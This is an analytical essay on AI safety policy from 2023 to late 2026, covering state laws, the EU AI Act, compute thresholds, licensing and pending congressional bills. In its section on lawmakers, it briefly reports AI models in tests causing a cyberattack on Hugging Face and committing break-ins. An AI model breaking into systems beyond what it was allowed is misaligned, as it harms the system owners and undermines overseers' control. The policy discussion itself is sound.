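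California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, an outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency. That September he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it leaves out the shutdown and audit requirements.

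New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. By October 2026 Illinois had a similar law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

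Anton Leicht had worried that the defeat of SB 1047 would discourage other politicians. It does not seem to have discouraged those in the states, since three states passed laws within about two years of the veto. The defeat did eliminate the strictest requirements, although one later returned in another form. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, under which California will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). A companion law sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither law includes the "kill switch" from SB 1047. The independent organisations resemble the private regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2020, so that idea may have taken six years to become law.

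In Europe, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less certain that the Commission will use these powers. The head of CeSIA warns in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that even companies that plainly break the Act could face no meaningful penalties, and points to the EU's weak enforcement of its social media law.

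### Muehlhauser's 12 ideas, three years on

Muehlhauser's April 2023 list is a convenient sample of what the field wanted. He wrote it for the United States, but the table below also covers other major governments. The last column shows who was still promoting each idea in 2025 or 2026, which may not include Muehlhauser.

| Idea | Furthest step by a government | Adopted by December 2026? | Recent support |
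|---|---|---|---|
| Control exports of frontier models | US rule of January 2025 for models above 10^26 operations, dropped that May | Briefly | No clear sign |
| Require security features on advanced chips | US bills to make exported chips confirm their location | No | Sponsors in both parties |
| Track advanced chips and license large clusters | US reporting duty for large clusters, 2023 to 2025 | Briefly, without the licence | No clear sign |
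| Track and license frontier models | EU notification above 10^25 operations; informal US review before release | In part | Divided over licences |
| Require strong information security | EU duty for the largest models | Yes | Center for AI Policy, until it closed |
| Require testing, some of it by independent auditors | EU duty on developers to test; California law on outside assessors | In part | Sponsors of three texts in Congress |
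| Fund research on alignment and evaluation | British grants for alignment research | Yes, on a small scale | AI company employees, for related work |
| Fund research on defensive security | US contest for systems that find and repair software flaws | Yes, in a broad form | No clear sign |
| Exempt safety collaboration from antitrust law | US bill on sharing security information | No | Sponsors in both parties, for sharing information |
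| Require incident reports | EU, California, New York and Illinois | Yes | Sponsors of several bills |
| Clarify developers' liability | EU directive covering software, in effect from 9 December 2026 | In part | Sponsors of a House draft |
| Make rapid shutdown possible | US bill requiring a kill switch | No | Sponsors in both parties |

By this count, governments have adopted four of the ideas and parts of three more. The United States tried two others and dropped them, and the remaining three have got no further than bills. The scoring is a judgement, and an obscure regulation it missed could change a row. The antitrust score, for example, is generous, because the bill in that row covers only part of what Muehlhauser wanted. It would help companies share information about attacks and other security risks, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta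 and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

The list was written for Washington, but Congress has not enacted any of the list's requirements for companies. Most of the binding rules that remain are European.

Governments have at least partly adopted seven of the ideas, and none has turned out to be an obvious mistake. This is weak evidence against the fear that early proposals would do harm, because the measures that passed were mostly reporting duties, developers' own tests and research grants, which were never likely to do much damage. Governments have had almost no experience with licensed clusters or remote shutdown, where the case for caution was strongest.

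How a measure turned out would not prove whether pressing for it had been wise. In the earlier illustration, a policy with a 55% chance of doing good was worth supporting but would still have done harm 45% of the time, so someone who backed it and saw it fail might have reasoned well. Likewise, the survival of four ideas does not show that Muehlhauser could have known in 2021 that they were safe to promote. It is more useful to ask whether people learned anything from events that they could have found out earlier.

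### Licensing fell out of favour, then came back

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic had opposed licensing since 2023. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal included licences in their 2023 framework, but later wrote a bill that would instead create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.

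The people who dropped licensing had several possible reasons. Competition with China became a bigger concern, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025. The new administration was hostile to regulation. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in releasing models quickly, so Altman's change of mind may not reflect anything he learned about policy. None of the people who dropped licensing could point to a licensing system for frontier models that had been tried and failed. The Center for AI Policy kept promoting its own licensing bill.

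The idea of licensing then returned unexpectedly. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The scheme was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Yet in the same month the administration intervened in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI.

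CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that officials finished a framework for the tests in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement "de facto" licensing. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

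The failure to agree on a licensing law therefore left decisions about releases to government officials working from a secret document. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a lack of finished designs did harm. The administration could at least have copied a public draft that named an agency, listed tests and set a deadline for decisions, and critics could have compared that draft with the secret version. But the White House might well have preferred secrecy anyway.

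### The trouble with counting operations

Biden's order, SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act all used training compute to pick out the models that needed attention. DeepSeek soon showed how quickly such a number can date. One can estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable values) that a model uses for each token, and then by the number of tokens it learns from. A token is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the company built its January 2025 release, uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

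6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at roughly $5.6 million. The model matched or beat the original GPT-4 on most tests, using about a seventh of the compute that researchers had estimated for GPT-4. A compute threshold set in 2023 to catch models as capable as GPT-4 would have missed it.

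Models that reason at length before answering created another problem for thresholds based on training compute. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning about a hard question instead of 1,000 uses about a hundred times as much compute on the answer, and it may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong. Its training compute is the same in both cases, so a training threshold cannot distinguish a model run with little reasoning from the same model run with a lot.

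Some of this was foreseeable. In the first of his 12 ideas, Muehlhauser wanted to restrict access to frontier models through online services because a customer could use a large model's answers to train a much smaller one that performed similarly. The smaller model might fall below any limit on training compute.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold is only a way to choose which models to examine more closely, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. New abilities usually appear first in models that are expensive to train, and cheaper ones catch up later. Testing the expensive models therefore gives regulators some warning of what cheap models will soon be able to do. Lawmakers can also revise the number. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold and extend the rules to individual models below it.

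Legislators have mostly kept the compute threshold and added to it. California's SB 53 still uses 10^26 operations but reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 bases coverage on the company. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, said in a release from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development. A company that spends billions on research is easy to identify, even if it trains any one model very efficiently.

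This episode partly supports both sides. A 2023 statute with a fixed number would have looked outdated within two years, as critics of the Center for AI Policy's bill had predicted. But the Center's bill already had the remedy, a clause that lets officials update the number, so the field did not need years of further research to think of it.

### Did the window open before the harms?

Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) made the most careful case that advocates had moved too early. ChatGPT drew attention to AI before most of the dangerous abilities existed, so advocates had to seek rules for future systems, such as models that could help with large cyberattacks or escape their users' control.

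Leicht thought this had two drawbacks. To justify strict rules, advocates had to describe frightening possibilities, and officials tended to remember those but not the caveats. Some came to see AI-designed pathogens as a more urgent danger than later evidence supported, which damaged the credibility of the people who had warned them. The rules also imposed paperwork immediately, while their benefits were years away, so they attracted few supporters and many opponents. After SB 1047, those opponents knew each other and which arguments worked.

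He would have preferred advocates to focus on building institutions. The AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States attracted little opposition, gained expertise and could speak with authority once the risks became clearer. He expected moderately serious harms to raise awareness anyway before anything worse happened. He admitted that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, because there may then be no warning. He said that people who believed 2023 was the only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

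Much of this looked right by the autumn of 2026. Alarming incidents came before any catastrophe and brought politicians back to the subject. CAISI, the renamed American institute, gave Congress an existing body to build on, and one of the strongest new bills would give it new powers.

Leicht's hope that tangible risks would make AI harder to politicise has held up less well. In September 2026 Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and compared it to the investigations into his links with Russia (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Europe's experience also counts against Leicht. The AI Act was the kind of early, unpopular rule he thought unwise, but because lawmakers passed it in 2024, the Commission's enforcement powers took effect within weeks of the first serious incidents. If they had waited for the incidents, they would have been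 starting a process that took them three years the first time.

### The end of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which had gone furthest in drafting a licensing law, ran out of money in 2025 and closed before Congress returned to the subject. In two years, its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides and persuaded three offices to strengthen draft bills, for example by giving a safety office more powers. The staff also drafted smaller pieces of model legislation on cybersecurity, whistleblowers and planning by frontier developers.

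Green-Lowe, the Center's director, blamed funders who understood research better than lobbying. One of his former staff blamed both the funders and the Center. In the former employee's account, funders set too high a bar for advocacy, partly because a clumsy campaign can do more damage than a useless paper, and less than 3% of the money for AI safety went to advocacy. The former employee also said the Center hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about the Center's direction, and two members of the founding team left early.

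The former employee at first put more of the blame on the funders, but changed position after people who knew the funding world said the Center's own failings were the main problem. That change makes the account more believable than one that simply defends the Center. The former employee also reported that every funder had at least briefly considered the Center, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed it several times. The head of CeSIA, however, thought the Center's strategy was sound and could not understand why nobody would fund it.

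These explanations are compatible, because a funder nervous about advocacy will be quicker to give up on a group with staffing problems. The closure is poor evidence that advocacy does not work, since even the former employee said that nobody really knew how much the Center had achieved. The Center had planned for a moment when Congress would suddenly want legislation, which came the year after it closed.

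### Lawmakers ask again

In July 2026 an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that month asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging Congress to pass a safety law.

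This time Congress had plenty of draft legislation. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for a federal testing programme was already before the Senate, and they pressed for a vote on it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill that would require incident reports and require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down. Lieu's office listed the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, among the bill's supporters.

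The FRONTIER Act had developed especially fast. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft in June. They introduced its core as a bill with sponsors from both parties only seven weeks later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay that welcomed the bill. The Senate had been much slower after ChatGPT. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held nine forums with more than 150 experts in the autumn of 2023. Its *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed areas of agreement and mostly encouraged committees to consider writing legislation.

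Some of the new federal text came from earlier law. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's SB 53 defines it almost identically. Wiener's narrower bill thus gave Congress wording that lawyers had already debated and companies had begun to work under, which made it more useful to drafters than any discussion paper from before 2023.

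For most of the other bills, it is easier to find out who endorsed them than who wrote them. Years of conversation also had some effect. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026) that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and had been hearing about the danger to humanity for years. The head of CeSIA counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

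### What Congress did with the drafts

The most promising attempt to legislate before the November elections was a negotiation between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that also involved the Republican leader, John Thune. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have given developers a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said the two parties still did not agree on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before then.

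On 29 September the White House announced an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls, outside audits and review by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no means of enforcement (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies promised to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The US government had responded to ChatGPT similarly, with voluntary promises from seven companies in July 2023.

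Members of Congress continued to write bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three texts proposed by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
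| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Meet government safety standards | Get approval before release | Evaluation, without binding federal standards |
| Distinctive feature | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for what models do | A full licensing system | The lightest rules of the three |

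The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Its sponsors had released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act had lost its leading Republican because Obernolte had not formally joined it.

The field's main ideas had thus moved up the scale of readiness since 2023:

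| Idea | Level in spring 2023 | Level in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for frontier models | Between 1 and 2 | 3, with one senator behind the text |
| Independent testing | 1 | Between 3 and 4 in Congress; law in California |
| Incident reports | 1 | Between 3 and 4 in Congress; law in three states |
| Shutdown | 1 | Between 3 and 4, with sponsors in both parties |
| Liability | 1 | 3, as a discussion draft |

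Congress had nevertheless passed none of these bills by early December. The shortage of legal text that Akash Wasil encountered in 2023 had largely ended, but the old obstacles remained. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, the two parties disagreed, and the president opposed regulation. This supports the earlier comparison of campaigns, in which having a bill mattered less than whether opponents could win by doing nothing.

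A finished text might still have been useful in 2023, when the White House wanted to act, whereas in 2026 it preferred voluntary agreements. The 2026 bills may also look better prepared partly because lawmakers had real incidents to write about and three state laws to borrow from.

Changes to the bills also give some support to waiting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws. By December, none of the three leading texts would have overridden stronger state rules. If Congress had passed the June draft immediately, safety advocates might have lost more at the state level than they gained at the federal level.

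Speaker Johnson gave another reason for patience, saying that new technology and a lack of consensus had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. Some of them may well have been. But AI changes so fast that this claim will always be partly true, which makes it convenient for a politician who does not want to hold a vote.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. Democrats then take control, and the sponsors can reintroduce their bills. Hashim and his co-authors thought the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three, was that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Even if the new Congress passed it in its first week, most of those measures would not apply until the summer of 2028.
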